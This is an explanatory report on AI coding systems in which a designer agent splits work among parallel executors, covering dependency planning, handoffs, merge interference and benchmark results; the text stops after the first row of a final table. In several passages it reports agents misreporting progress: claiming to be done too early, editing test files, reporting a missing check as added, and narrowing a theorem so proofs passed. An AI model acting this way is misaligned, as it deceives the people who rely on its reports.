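# Multi-agent coding systems led by a designer agent: parallel work, escalation, merging and human oversight

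## What is a coding system with a designer agent and parallel executors?

A multi-agent coding system is software in which several AI agents build or change a program together. In one common arrangement, a single agent, the designer, holds the overall goal. It decides what the team will build, splits the work into pieces, hands them out and collects the results. The other agents, the executors, work in parallel, each writing the code for one piece. A person makes the request at the start and usually checks something at the end, but how much that person sees in between varies widely between systems.

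### A single coding agent

A large language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison writes that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back. This repeats until the model replies that the task is finished. A coding agent has tools for both writing and running code, so it receives any error messages from its code and can try again.

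The harness is the ordinary program around the model. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a coding agent as a harness that extends a model with hidden instructions and callable tools. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a bug in an application's login code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might read several files, run the existing tests to see which ones fail, edit the code, run the tests again, fix an error found by a style checker, and run the tests once more before saving. The model chooses each step, and the harness executes the commands, collects the output, manages permissions and controls when the loop ends. In a multi-agent system, the harness also starts the agents and carries their messages. This division matters for safety because a limit in the harness holds whatever the model writes, unlike an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow.

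A model's context is everything it has before it at a given moment, including the instructions, the conversation, the files it has read and the output of every command. Context has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the limit covers both what goes in and what the model writes, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn can use it up. This limit is one of the main reasons for using several agents. Each executor has its own context, which it can fill with the details of one piece of the work, and sends the designer only a short report. The drawbacks are that the designer doesn't receive anything the executor learned but left out of the report, and that executors working in parallel may not know about each other's decisions.

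### Where the code lives

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of changes to them. A commit is one saved set of changes. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets someone work on a new feature without changing the main branch. Merging brings the commits of one branch into another. Git, the version-control program that most of these systems use, can usually merge automatically when two branches changed different parts of a file. When they changed the same lines, Git stops and whoever is merging has to choose what to keep. On sites such as GitHub, a proposal to merge is called a pull request, and others can read the changes and comment on them before accepting them.

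A worktree is an extra working copy of a repository in its own folder. Two agents in separate worktrees can edit the same file at the same time without affecting each other's copy, until someone merges the two versions. Products differ in whether they use worktrees. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents can each have a worktree, but the members of an "agent team" share one set of files. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* advises users to give each member different files.

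The test suite is a collection of small programs that run the software and check the results, for example that adding a task makes the list one item longer. Unless a person reads the code, the test suite is an agent's main evidence that its change works, but it only covers what someone thought to test.

### The designer and the executors

The names for the two kinds of agent vary. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for the agent teams just mentioned, calls them a team lead and teammates. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) calls them a parent orchestrator and its subagents. Other sources call the agent in charge a manager, lead or planner, and the rest workers or engineers. From here on, this report uses *designer* for the agent in charge and *executor* for each of the others.

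Real systems divide work between designer and executors to varying degrees. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a team with a manager, a researcher, an engineer and a reviewer. The manager writes no code. It decides who acts next, and every message between the others passes through it. The researcher studies the repository and writes the specification for the engineer, so the manager and researcher share the designer's job. Both run on a larger general-purpose model, while the engineer uses a smaller one specialised in code. In Claude Code's agent teams, by contrast, the executors can message each other directly, pick up the next free task from a shared list without waiting for the designer, and take instructions directly from the person.

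Some parallel work has no designer agent. A programmer who starts five agents on five unrelated bugs and checks on each is doing the designer's job. Claude Code can also run many subagents from a script, in which case the plan is written in ordinary code and no model decides at each turn what to do next.

### An example: tasks that repeat

Suppose a small to-do application lets users add a task with a due date, tick it off, and export their list to a calendar. Its maintainer wants to add recurring tasks, so that "take out the bins" comes back every Monday. The work falls into five pieces.

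| Piece | What the executor does | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| A. Database change | Adds a field to each stored task that records how often it repeats | At once |
| B. Server logic | Creates the next task when a user ticks off a repeating one | After A |
| C. Screen | Adds a menu for choosing how often a task repeats | After A |
| D. Calendar export | Writes repeating tasks into the file that calendar programs read | After A |
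| E. Integration test | Checks that all the parts work together | After B, C and D |

The division is invented, but Osmani demonstrated a very similar one with a small bookmarks manager. One executor built the database code while another built the rules for valid input, and each wrote a report. A third read both reports and then built the part of the server that answers requests. Osmani puts the total at roughly 220,000 tokens and calls the arrangement "cost-neutral", but he gives no figures for a single agent doing the same job.

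### Two uses of parallel executors

Parallel executors can each build a different piece of one project, which needs all the pieces, or they can all attempt the same piece. In the second case, three executors might each write the server logic without seeing one another's work. A person, a test suite or another model then picks the best version and discards the other two.

Dividing the project saves time. Suppose A takes ten minutes, B thirty, C and D twenty each, and E fifteen. A single agent needs 95 minutes. A team needs 55, plus the designer's own time, because B, C and D overlap. Adding more executors will not reduce that while A, B and E have to follow one another. The hard part is making the three results fit together. Competing attempts at B save no time and cost about three times as much for that piece. They improve the chance that at least one version is right, but that is worth little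 without a reliable way to tell which one it is.

Both uses occur in practice. Anthropic recommends agent teams for new features, where each member owns a separate piece, and for debugging, where each member tests a different theory about the cause. Debugging this way is close to competing attempts, but differs somewhat because ruling out a theory is useful in itself. Benkovich and Valkov mention a purer case of competing attempts, a system called TRAE, which generates several candidate fixes for one problem, prunes them and selects one. A designer can also combine the two uses, for example by dividing the to-do project into its five pieces and giving only B to three executors.

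### From request to merged code

The maintainer asks the designer, in one sentence, to let users make a task repeat. The designer reads the repository to see how the application stores tasks and how the export works. It then decides that the new field will hold one of four words: never, daily, weekly or monthly. B, C and D all depend on this decision, and the executors will not see each other's code, so the designer includes it in every assignment.

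A is short. Its executor adds the field in its own worktree, runs the test suite and commits the change. It then sends back a handoff, a report on the finished work that lists any doubts or departures from the assignment. The designer merges A into a branch for the whole feature. The harness then starts three executors, each in a fresh worktree that already contains A.

The executor on B soon reaches a question that the request doesn't answer. If a task is due every Monday and the user ticks it off on Thursday, is the next one due the coming Monday or a week after Thursday? For taking out the bins, it's Monday because the lorry comes on a fixed day, but for watering a plant it's probably the following Thursday. If the executor guessed, its own tests would pass either way, because it would write them to match the guess. Instead, it passes the question up to the designer, which is called escalation.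 The designer finds no answer in the request or the repository, so it asks the maintainer, giving both options and the example of the bins, while work on C and D continues.

The maintainer replies that repetition should count from the due date. The designer sends the answer to the executors on B and D, since the calendar has to show the same dates as the application. The executor on D later reports in its handoff that the export leaves out tasks without a due date, because a calendar entry needs one. The designer accepts this without asking anyone. It merges B, C and D one at a time and runs the test suite after each. Then the executor on E writes a test that creates a weekly task, ticks it off three days late, and checks the next date both on the screen and in the export. The test passes. The designer opens a pull request that lists the changes, the maintainer's decision about dates and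 its own decision about the export. The maintainer reads it and merges the feature into the main branch.

### How these systems came about

The early teams, from the summer of 2023, worked by role-play. In *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), copies of one model played chief executive, technology chief, programmer, reviewer and tester, and talked in pairs through design, coding and testing, for at most ten rounds per subtask. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaced the chat with documents. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into file lists and interface definitions, a project manager distributed the tasks, and an engineer and a tester did the rest. In both systems the roles took turns, so the work was divided by stage and hardly at all by part of the program. Both wrote small new programs from a short description, averaging about 144 lines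 for ChatDev and 251 for MetaGPT, each on its own paper's test tasks. Each paper also found its own system well ahead of the other. *MetaGPT* reports a score of 3.75 out of 4 for whether its code ran, against 2.25 for ChatDev, while *ChatDev* reports that 88% of its programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. These conflicting results make it hard to tell which design was better. Qian and colleagues thought such systems suited prototypes more than complex real applications. Better models then removed much of the advantage over working alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, MetaGPT had solved 85.9%, while *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 67.0% for a single agent of that period. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team solved 93.2% and the single agent 90.2%.

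Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) is an influential account of one agent directing several others in parallel, though its system searched for information and did not write software. The lead agent made a plan, started three to five subagents at once, and read their results before deciding whether to start more. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague instructions led several subagents to run the same searches. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed the improvement mainly to the extra tokens. It doubted that coding would benefit as much, because most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel. The same month,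 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against letting several agents write in parallel at all. By 2026 companies were using multiple agents for coding anyway. Cursor, which makes a code editor, set a large group of agents to write a web browser. Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, reported that by their own measurement their team of four roles resolved 72.4% of 500 real GitHub issues. A single engineer role did the implementation. In March 2026, Osmani listed about a dozen tools for running several coding agents at once, though in many of them a person still assigns the work. Claude Code now has a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which opens its own pull request. Its agent teams are still experimental and off by default.

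## How does the designer split a project and hand out the pieces?

To split a project, the designer has to decide what the pieces are, which of them must wait for others, and what each executor needs to know before it starts. This was easy for the to-do application, which had five pieces and an obvious order, but it's much harder on a large project. Cursor's attempt to have agents write a web browser shows how it can go wrong. The company tried several ways of organising the agents and explained publicly why it dropped each one.

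### Cursor's browser project

Lin's project in *Towards self-driving codebases* began with a single agent. He asked it for a detailed plan for a browser and kept nudging it to continue. It lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was far from finished. He then had the agent draw up a graph of the major pieces of work and manually started other agents on those pieces. This produced more code, but the results weren't much better, because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

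The next version had many agents and no designer. The agents had equal roles and coordinated through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded it. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the harness used a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Even when locking worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting, and 20 of them did about as much work as one to three would have. (Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gives the figure as two or three.) Cursor then removed the lock and let any agent read the file at any time, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the whole project, so they all made small, safe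 changes and avoided the difficult parts.

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote out the approach and the expected results. A lead agent then took responsibility for completing the whole plan and handed tasks to workers. (Cursor called this lead agent the "executor", though its job was closer to a designer's.) When the lead agent finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, because the workers could concentrate on their own tasks while one agent was responsible for the whole plan. But the system was rigid. Each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the planner did all its planning at the start. When new problems came up, some agents kept working in a useless direction until the next round.

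To make the system more flexible, Cursor removed the planner and let the lead agent plan as it went along, without waiting for every worker. Cursor soon removed the judge too. The lead agent now had to plan, explore the code, start workers, check on them, review and edit their code, merge it, and decide when the project was finished. The agent started sleeping at random, stopped running workers, did the work itself and claimed to be done too early. Lin attributes this to the agent having too many roles at once. That seems plausible, though he doesn't report a test in which Cursor removed the roles one at a time.

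In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. When part of the project is large enough to divide further, the planner starts a subplanner for that part, which can start subplanners of its own. Workers carry out the tasks, each in its own copy of the repository, without information about the larger system or contact with other agents. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. A later post, Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, attributes the design's success mainly to context. Planners don't fill their context with the details of the code, and workers, which never plan, can use all of theirs for one narrow task. Lin suspects that this matters more than the parallel work itself.

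This history is useful, but it isn't an experiment. Cursor sells coding agents, it switched models during the project, and Lin gives no scores for the different designs on a common task. His two accounts of the browser also differ slightly, as only the earlier one has a judge at the end of each cycle. His explanations of the failures are more convincing than his ranking of the designs, because Cursor logged every message and command and could see, for example, that agents were waiting for locks.

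### What a handoff is for

In the final design, a worker's only message to the rest of the system is its handoff. According to Lin, the handoff describes what the worker did, its concerns, findings and feedback, and any departures from the assignment. The harness delivers it to the planner that requested the work, even if that planner had already judged its work complete. The planner then fetches the latest code and can create new tasks.

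Suppose the executor on B, the to-do application's server logic, notices that the application stores due dates without a time zone, so a task that someone ticks off near midnight can move to the wrong day. If the executor could only report "finished", the designer would merge B without knowing about the problem. With the extra note, the designer can add a piece of work to correct the stored dates, and it can change the calendar export assignment if nobody has started on that yet. The designer could not have planned this work before anyone had looked closely at the date code.

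Subplanners send handoffs to the planner above them in the same way, so information moves upwards without all the agents having to stop and exchange findings. If two workers belong to different subplanners, one receives the other's findings only if a planner above both workers relays them. Cognition built a similar system, in which a manager copy of its agent Devin starts child copies. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that this relaying did not happen by default, and he thinks this is because the models' training never required it.

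### CAID, step by step

Lin describes the roles in Cursor's system in some detail, but says less about how a planner chooses the next task. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, explain that choice for a smaller system called CAID, which has one manager and, in the main experiments, two or four engineers. They tested CAID on completing a Python library from a skeleton of empty functions and on writing the code to reproduce a research paper.

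The manager first makes sure the repository runs. If the code refers to a function that doesn't exist yet, the manager can add a stub with the function's name and inputs but no working code. It commits these changes to the main branch so that all the engineers start from the same code.

Next, the manager draws a dependency graph. Each point is a unit of work, usually a file, and an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. For a Python library, the manager finds the arrows by reading each file's import statements, which list the other files it uses. It also checks which files each test exercises. Geng and Neubig added this step because agents that split the work however they liked tended to miss important parts.

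The graph determines what can start. A unit is ready only when the manager has merged everything it depends on into the main branch. If $M_t$ is the set of units that the manager has merged by round $t$, and $N(v)$ is the set of units that $v$ depends on, then $v$ is ready when all of $N(v)$ lies within $M_t$:

$$N(v) \subseteq M_t.$$

A unit that depends on an earlier one has to wait until the manager has merged the earlier one into the main branch, even if another engineer has already finished it in a separate worktree. New worktrees are copies of the main branch, so an engineer who started on the server logic before the manager merged the database change would have to guess what the new field looked like.

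The manager then divides the work into no more groups than there are engineers. It assigns two files to the same engineer if they are tightly coupled or depend on each other. Within a group, the manager prioritizes units that allow tests to run sooner or that come early in the chain of dependencies.

The manager writes each assignment in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. The fields specify the engineer, the task, the file, the functions to write and a rough level of difficulty, followed by instructions in prose. The manager also lists the tasks it is holding back and what each one is waiting for. Because the format is fixed, the harness can check an assignment automatically before sending it. The instructions must summarise the relevant parts of the repository, so that the engineer doesn't need to explore it again, and explain what each function should do. They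 must also describe any function the engineer will rely on but someone else is still writing. The manager isn't allowed to include code.

After that, CAID runs in a loop. The engineers work in parallel, and the manager waits for one of them to commit. The manager then tries to merge the commit (the engineer has to fix any conflict), updates the graph, and either gives that engineer another ready unit or leaves it idle until there is one. The other engineers keep working, so one slow engineer holds up only the units that depend on its work. The loop ends when the manager has merged every unit or the system reaches a limit on rounds or steps.

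These rules still leave a lot to the manager's judgement. Geng and Neubig compare two runs on a library called minitorch, made with different prompts. In one, the manager assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, a file that many of the tests need, and the result passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other, the manager kept several engineers busy but never assigned that file, and the result passed 8.7%, below a single agent's 17.4%. On another library, simpy, four engineers with separate files reached 92.1%. With eight engineers, the manager gave several of them different functions in the same file, and the pass rate fell to 44.3%. These are individual runs, so the size of the differences doesn't mean much, but bad assignments fit well with the timelines of what each engineer was working on.

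### The longest chain

As the first to-do example showed, extra executors can't shorten a chain of pieces that must be done in order, so a project takes at least as long as the longest chain in its dependency graph. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes another system that plans from a dependency graph, calls this chain the critical path, the usual term in project management.

Suppose the to-do application is larger than before and the pieces take longer: 30 minutes for A (the database change), 60 for B (the server logic), 45 for C (the screen), 40 for D (the calendar export) and 25 for E (the integration test). A single agent would take 200 minutes to do them in turn. Suppose also that the export has to calculate future dates exactly as the server does, so D uses a function from B. B and C depend on A, D depends on B, and E depends on the other four.

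| Piece | Minutes | Runs from–to if D waits for B | Runs from–to if D needs only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Database change | 30 | 0–30 | 0–30 |
| B. Server logic | 60 | 30–90 | 30–90 |
| C. Screen | 45 | 30–75 | 30–75 |
| D. Calendar export | 40 | 90–130 | 30–70 |
| E. Integration test | 25 | 130–155 | 90–115 |

If D waits for B, the longest chain is A, B, D, E, which takes 30 + 60 + 40 + 25 = 155 minutes. The speed-up over a single agent is 200/155, or about 1.29. Two executors are enough to achieve this, and a third would have nothing to do.

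The executor on D can start before B is finished if it knows the date function's interface, meaning the function's name, the information it takes and what it returns. The designer can settle this interface before B starts. For example, it could decide that the function takes a due date and one of the four words for how often the task repeats, and returns the next due date. The executor on D can then write its code against that description while another executor writes the function. D now needs only A, so the longest chain is A, B, E, and the project takes 115 minutes. The speed-up is 200/115, or about 1.74. This plan needs a third executor. With only two, one of them has to do both C and D, and the project takes 140 minutes.

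Settling the interface saves 40 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes the designer less time than that. But the designer might get it wrong. The executor on B might discover that the function also needs the user's time zone. In a bad case, another executor has to restart D once B is finished, and the project is back to 155 minutes plus the time the designer spent on the interface. It also pays for D twice. The delay is longer if nobody notices the mismatch until the integration test.

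The designer could also settle the details of the database field in advance. B, C and D could then all start at once, the longest chain would be B and E, and the project would take 85 minutes, a speed-up of 2.35. To finish sooner, the designer would have to split B or shorten E. In this example, extra executors help only after the designer has made the decisions that let tasks run in parallel.

The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the executors informed about each other's work. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, include it by giving each possible division of the work $P$ a total cost of

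$$T(P) = W(P) + \alpha \cdot C(P).$$

Here $W(P)$ is the length of the longest chain, including the time pieces spend waiting for a busy executor. $C(P)$ is the sum of the dependencies between executors, each weighted by how much the two sides have to know about each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much $C(P)$ counts relative to time. Dividing the work more finely usually shortens the chain but creates more dependencies between executors.

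Their system, Co-Coder, looks for a division with a low total. A model first writes a blueprint that lists each file's functions, their inputs and the other files it uses. This is the same kind of early decision as the date function in the example, but for the whole project. The harness then groups closely related files. A file that almost every other file uses, such as a list of shared constants, gets its own executor. Most of the other executors will depend on that file no matter who writes it, so adding it to a group would only slow that group down. Files that use many others, such as the main entry point, all go to one executor.

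Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 28 small projects from two collections. On average it was 1.81 times as fast as a sequential version on one collection and 2.10 times as fast on the other. These are the developers' own measurements and exclude testing time, but they suggest the speed-ups in the worked example are realistic. On the second collection, a simpler system that divided the work file by file was 1.56 times as fast and cost 60% more.

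For some tasks, it isn't worth starting a team. *SquidAgent* (2026) has ordinary code make this choice, so that the model can't skip or override it. The code compares the total time for doing the tasks one after another with the planning time plus the time for the longest task. It runs the tasks in parallel only if the first figure is much larger. In the example, once D no longer needs B, the code would compare 145 minutes for B, C and D with 60 minutes plus the planning time. Before starting each batch of parallel workers, SquidAgent's designer writes down the conventions they must all follow. *Contract-Coding* (2026) gives every worker the complete project specification in place of the other workers' code, so that nobody has to wait for that code or read it.

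### When two planners decide the same question

Settling an interface early works only if a single agent settles it. Suppose one subplanner handles the server and another handles the calendar. Both need a rule for calculating the next date, but neither knows the other needs one, so each makes up its own. Both halves work when tested separately, but the application and the calendar show different dates.

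Cursor calls this "split-brain design", and Lin says it was the biggest coordination failure in the browser system. When Cursor later used the same system to rebuild the SQLite database program, the code ended up in 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the language programs use to query a database. An improved system settled on nine packages early and never added another. Too much had changed between the two systems to say which change was responsible.

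The problem is hard to avoid because programmers make many decisions without noticing them. As Yan puts it, "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that writes a function also chooses how to name things, what to do with missing data and how to report an error, even if its assignment never mentions these choices. Agents working in parallel will make some of them differently.

Cursor's first remedy was to change the planners' instructions. A planner must make design decisions itself, and no two parts it hands out may require deciding the same question. In the example, the planner above both subplanners would choose the date rule and include it in both assignments.

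This doesn't help when two planners know about each other and disagree. In Cursor's system, such planners kept changing the same files back and forth. A merge tool can combine their text but can't settle the disagreement, so Cursor has its agents record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two documents contradict each other, a separate agent merges them, and the references carry the result through to the code that depends on it. If someone deleted a document, an ordinary comment pointing to it could stay in the code for years, but a checked reference would make the next compile fail and show the agents where the problem was.

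### Too little instruction, and too much

A vague request wastes more time when hundreds of agents follow it, as they did in Cursor's system, than when one does. Cursor told the agents to implement the web's technical specifications, and they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. Cursor didn't mention speed at first, so the agents neglected it until Cursor added explicit instructions and time limits. They were supposed to write the browser from scratch but used some existing libraries until Cursor listed the banned ones in a later run. The first version also had an architecture unsuitable for a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. Anthropic's research system had similar trouble on a smaller scale.

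Lin found that firm limits, such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations", worked better than reminding agents to finish their work. (A TODO is a note in the code that marks something as unfinished.) Giving numbers also helped. When he asked a planner for "many tasks", it created only a few, but asking for "20-100 tasks" led to a much more ambitious plan. These are his impressions from the project, and he gives no measurements.

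A designer can also give too much instruction. At Cognition, the managers tended to tell the child agents exactly how to do their work, which according to Yan "backfires when the manager lacks deep codebase context". If the designer of the to-do feature tells an executor to put the date rule in a file that the application no longer uses, the executor may put it there. Yan attributes the overly detailed instructions to training on small delegated tasks. The managers also assumed that the child agents had information that was only in the manager's context. He doesn't report how often these problems occurred, but says each took dedicated work to fix and Cognition is still working on all of them.

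This points to a weakness in Cursor's final design. A planner that never touches the code keeps its context clear, but it knows less about the code than the workers do. The designer could sensibly respond by deciding only what affects more than one piece, such as the interface of the date function, and leaving the rest to the executor. CAID's ban on code in assignments encourages its manager to do this.

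Another response is to have an agent look at the code first. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a project at a physics institute in which agents rewrote a theorem from quantum physics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Before a difficult proof, the designer often sent a cheap agent to search the existing library for useful results and write a memo. It then attached the memo to the assignment of a more expensive agent, which wrote the proof. Finding the right existing result often saved the most effort.

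Automatic checks on a shared plan can miss important errors, as they did in the same project. The designer usually started three to five executors at a time, each with its own files to edit. They worked from a common blueprint, a readable document that linked every mathematical statement to the matching Lean code. A program checked that the links led to real code, but it couldn't check whether that code proved the statement the physicists intended. In the first round, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted the proofs because they were correct for those cases, and the agents built many later results on them. The physicists found the error when they reviewed the blueprint, and the agents then had to reorganise many of their earlier arguments. Lu and colleagues count this among the corrections that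 took the most work.

They reviewed the blueprint six times and found between 10 and 30 problems each time, with separate review agents helping them compare it with the published papers. *SPOQ* checks the plan earlier, before any executor starts, when mistakes are easiest to fix. A human specialist helps divide the work and approves the plan. The delay seems worthwhile when many executors will rely on the same decision. If the designer settles an interface early, they can all start sooner, but they will all build on any mistake in it.

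## Why do changes that work separately fail together?

The merged program can be wrong even when the designer has divided the project sensibly and every executor's piece passes its tests. Executors working in parallel start from the same copy of the code, and each tests its change against that copy. By the time the designer merges a change, that copy is out of date because the other executors have changed the program too.

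### Textual and semantic conflicts

A textual conflict occurs when two changes edit the same lines, or lines very close together, and Git stops the merge. Resolving it takes time, but nobody can overlook it. In a semantic conflict, Git merges the changes without reporting a conflict, but the resulting program misbehaves.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that reads and writes its prices directly in a database. One agent adds a cache of recently used prices so that the service queries the database less often. It also edits the existing update function so that changing a price removes the old one from the cache. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once. That agent has never seen the cache, so its function only writes to the database. Each change works on its own, and Git merges them cleanly. After the merge, a customer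 looks up an item that costs 100, and the service caches that price. A bulk update then lowers the price in the database to 80, but the next customer still sees 100 because the old price is still in the cache.

Adding the cache created a new rule that every price update must also clear the cached price, and the bulk update breaks it. Neither agent made a mistake, given the code it could see. Both agents' tests might still pass on the merged program. The natural test for a bulk update changes some prices and then looks one up, which works as long as the cache is still empty. To catch the fault, a test has to look up a price, run the bulk update and look up the same price again, and neither agent had any reason to write such a test.

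Other semantic conflicts are easier to catch. If one executor renames a function and another writes code that uses the old name, the merged program crashes when a test reaches that code.

### How to measure interference

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure how often two changes break each other. They count a failing test only if it passes with each change alone and fails with both together. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the sets of tests that fail with change A alone and change B alone, and let $F_{AB}$ be the set that fails after the merge. The interference is then

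$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|,$$

the number of tests that fail only in combination. The harness runs the tests for both tasks every time, and it merges exactly the same changes that it tested separately, so differences between two runs of an agent can't affect the result.

Xia and colleagues first tested each separate change only on its own task's tests, but tested the merged program on both sets. If change B alone broke one of A's tests, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like interference. Agents also sometimes edited the test files. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference in real pull requests disappeared.

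### One run in 834, and 105 in 108

The real cases came from 685 merged pull requests to Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Pairing those that had changed a file in common gave 4,262 candidates. The final set was 417 pairs in which both changes applied to the same starting code, merged without a textual conflict and had working tests. In a representative batch, about 36% of candidates were excluded because of a textual conflict. Agents running a GPT-5-class model then did the two tasks in each pair separately. One of the 834 runs showed interference, which was a single newly failing test.

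They also constructed cases from 12 existing Django functions. A script either renamed each function, added a required input or changed the type of its result. GPT-5.5, which could not see this change, wrote new code that used the function. For example, the script renamed `phone2numeric`, a Django function that turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 wrote a function that strips out spaces and hyphens and then calls `phone2numeric` by its old name. That code passed its tests alone and merged cleanly, but then crashed. The two changes interfered in 105 of 108 such runs (97%).

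The two rates fit together once the chance of failure is split into two parts:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{clash}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{clash}).$$

A clash here means that one change breaks something the other relies on. In the constructed cases, the script guarantees a clash, so the 97% figure measures only how often a clash makes the combined code fail, and only for three abrupt kinds of change. Such a high rate is unsurprising, since code that calls a function by a name that no longer exists will almost always fail. The real pull requests had few clashes, probably because their authors and reviewers had made them compatible before merging. For instance, in the real pair linked to `phone2numeric`, one pull request changed a different function's inputs but kept existing calls working.

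Neither rate measures how often parallel executors break each other's work in practice. Clashes may be more common than in Django's history because executors' changes haven't been reviewed, but executors don't rename a shared function in every change. The low rate also covers only failures that the existing tests could detect, and only pairs in which both agents had solved their own tasks. Xia and colleagues don't report how many of the 834 runs met that second condition. They say that measuring the everyday rate will require records of parallel agents' work from before anyone reviews or repairs it.

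The constructed cases are more informative about the remedy. When the agent received a short message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the other runs failed for a new reason. When the agent was told that a function now required an extra input, it sometimes edited the function itself, which caused a textual conflict with the other change. Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded. The messages were complete and accurate, and they described a finished change. A designer can send such a message before work starts if it planned the change itself, such as renaming a function. If an executor decides on the change halfway through its work, the designer usually learns of it from the handoff, when the other executor may also have finished.

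### Two agents that can talk

Executors could also tell each other about their changes as they go. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two small features to a real open-source library, with an average of about 52 changed lines per feature. Two agents each get one feature and can't see the other's assignment. They work in separate copies of the code but can message each other at any time. The harness then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. For each pair, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so the two features are compatible. But the features overlap by design, and the researchers' separate solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks.

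For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent. The table shows how many of the 652 tasks succeeded.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

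The two strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time as a pair and a little under half the time alone. Khatua and colleagues give the overall loss as 30%, 41% or about 50% in different places, while the counts in the table give 46% across all five models. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

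Messages hardly affected these results. GPT-5 solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without them, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. The messages did reduce textual conflicts. The conflict rate was 29.4% in runs where an agent shared a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% in the others. Agents were good at agreeing who would edit which lines, but they often didn't discuss what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add different options to the same function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. They never confirmed the default setting for one of the options, and their versions were inconsistent. Agents may have focused on lines partly because their instructions were to prevent merge conflicts and to coordinate "line-by-line".

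Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner couldn't have known because it had no access to the first agent's copy. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when a direct question never got an answer.

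CooperBench has no designer, so nobody sees both assignments or can send the work back after a bad merge. Its results are best read as a warning against letting a designer assign two overlapping tasks and leave the executors to sort out the overlap.

### Newer models on a similar test

The models in CooperBench date from 2025. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models on its own benchmark, ParallACT. The benchmark is meant to represent a large company where programmers send their own agents into the same code without knowing about each other. Each of the 155 cases has two requests, and a single program can satisfy both.

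In 70 "complementary" cases, the two changes have to agree on an interface. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In the other 85, "contradictory" cases, the obvious way of meeting one request conflicts with the other. In one example from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, both requests change the function that checks whether a variable name is valid. One replaces the function's rules, and the other adds an option for names that contain dots. A programmer who knew about both requests could easily write one function that meets them.

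The table gives the percentage of cases in which the final program satisfied both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 cases. The open-weight columns cover all 155 and average the results of three models (from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families), each run in two harnesses.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
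|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
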